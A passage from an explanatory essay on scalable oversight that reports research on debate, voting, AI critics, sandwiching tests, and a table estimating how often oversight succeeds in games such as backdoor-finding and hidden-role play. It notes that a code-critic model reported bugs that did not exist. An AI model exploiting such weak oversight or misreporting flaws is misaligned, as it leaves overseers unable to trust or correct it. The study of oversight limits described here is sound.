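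| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates are much less encouraging than the results from the debates about stories. They fell further for stronger systems, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. But they depend on extrapolating from game scores, and in most of the games the overseer had few of the advantages a developer would have, such as being able to examine the model's internal workings. The estimates are therefore stronger evidence that a chain of overseers can fail than that it must fail.

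Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues (2025) compared cooperative discussion, in which several models exchange answers and try to agree, with a simple vote on seven standard tests. Voting accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to discussion. These discussions differ from debates in which each side tries to win, but the result matters for H's helpers. If ten of them confer before answering, H may learn little more than he would by counting ten separate answers, and the answers may be less varied.

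Criticism can help in a more limited way. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws. But the models sometimes seemed to detect a bad answer without being able to identify its flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticize code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

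Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) suggested that judging a criticism of a criticism may be easier than judging the original answer, and reported that people's accuracy on exam questions tended to rise with each added level of criticism. This would help H if it also held on fuzzy tasks. It might not, because exam questions have correct answers, while two critics of a launch plan may disagree because they care about different things.

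### How far the tests reach fuzzy tasks

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure whether the overseer was right. A common design is *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that a model could do better than ordinary people can, but that experts can still judge. Ordinary people then try to get good work out of the model, using methods such as debate, and experts check how well they did.

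The founder could run a version of this test. She might ask an assistant and its critics which of last year's suppliers were likely to deliver late, without showing them what happened, and then check their answers against the records. She could also have an experienced launch manager review a plan that she had approved with AI help. Good results would justify more trust in the assistant on similar work. But she still wouldn't know whether to trust a plan that the manager can't judge either, and amplification is meant to produce such plans eventually.

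The book summaries come closest to the founder's task, since readers had to weigh many qualities at once. But a fixed procedure divided the books, so no overseer had to decide what mattered, and a weak summary harmed nobody. The puzzles tested repeated amplification but not human judgment, which the debates tested only in single decisions. A convincing test for a personal assistant would need people to divide open-ended work over several rounds of amplification and independent experts to check whether mistakes had grown. The experts' job would get harder with each round, because the better amplification works, the sooner the assistant's plans go beyond what they can assess.
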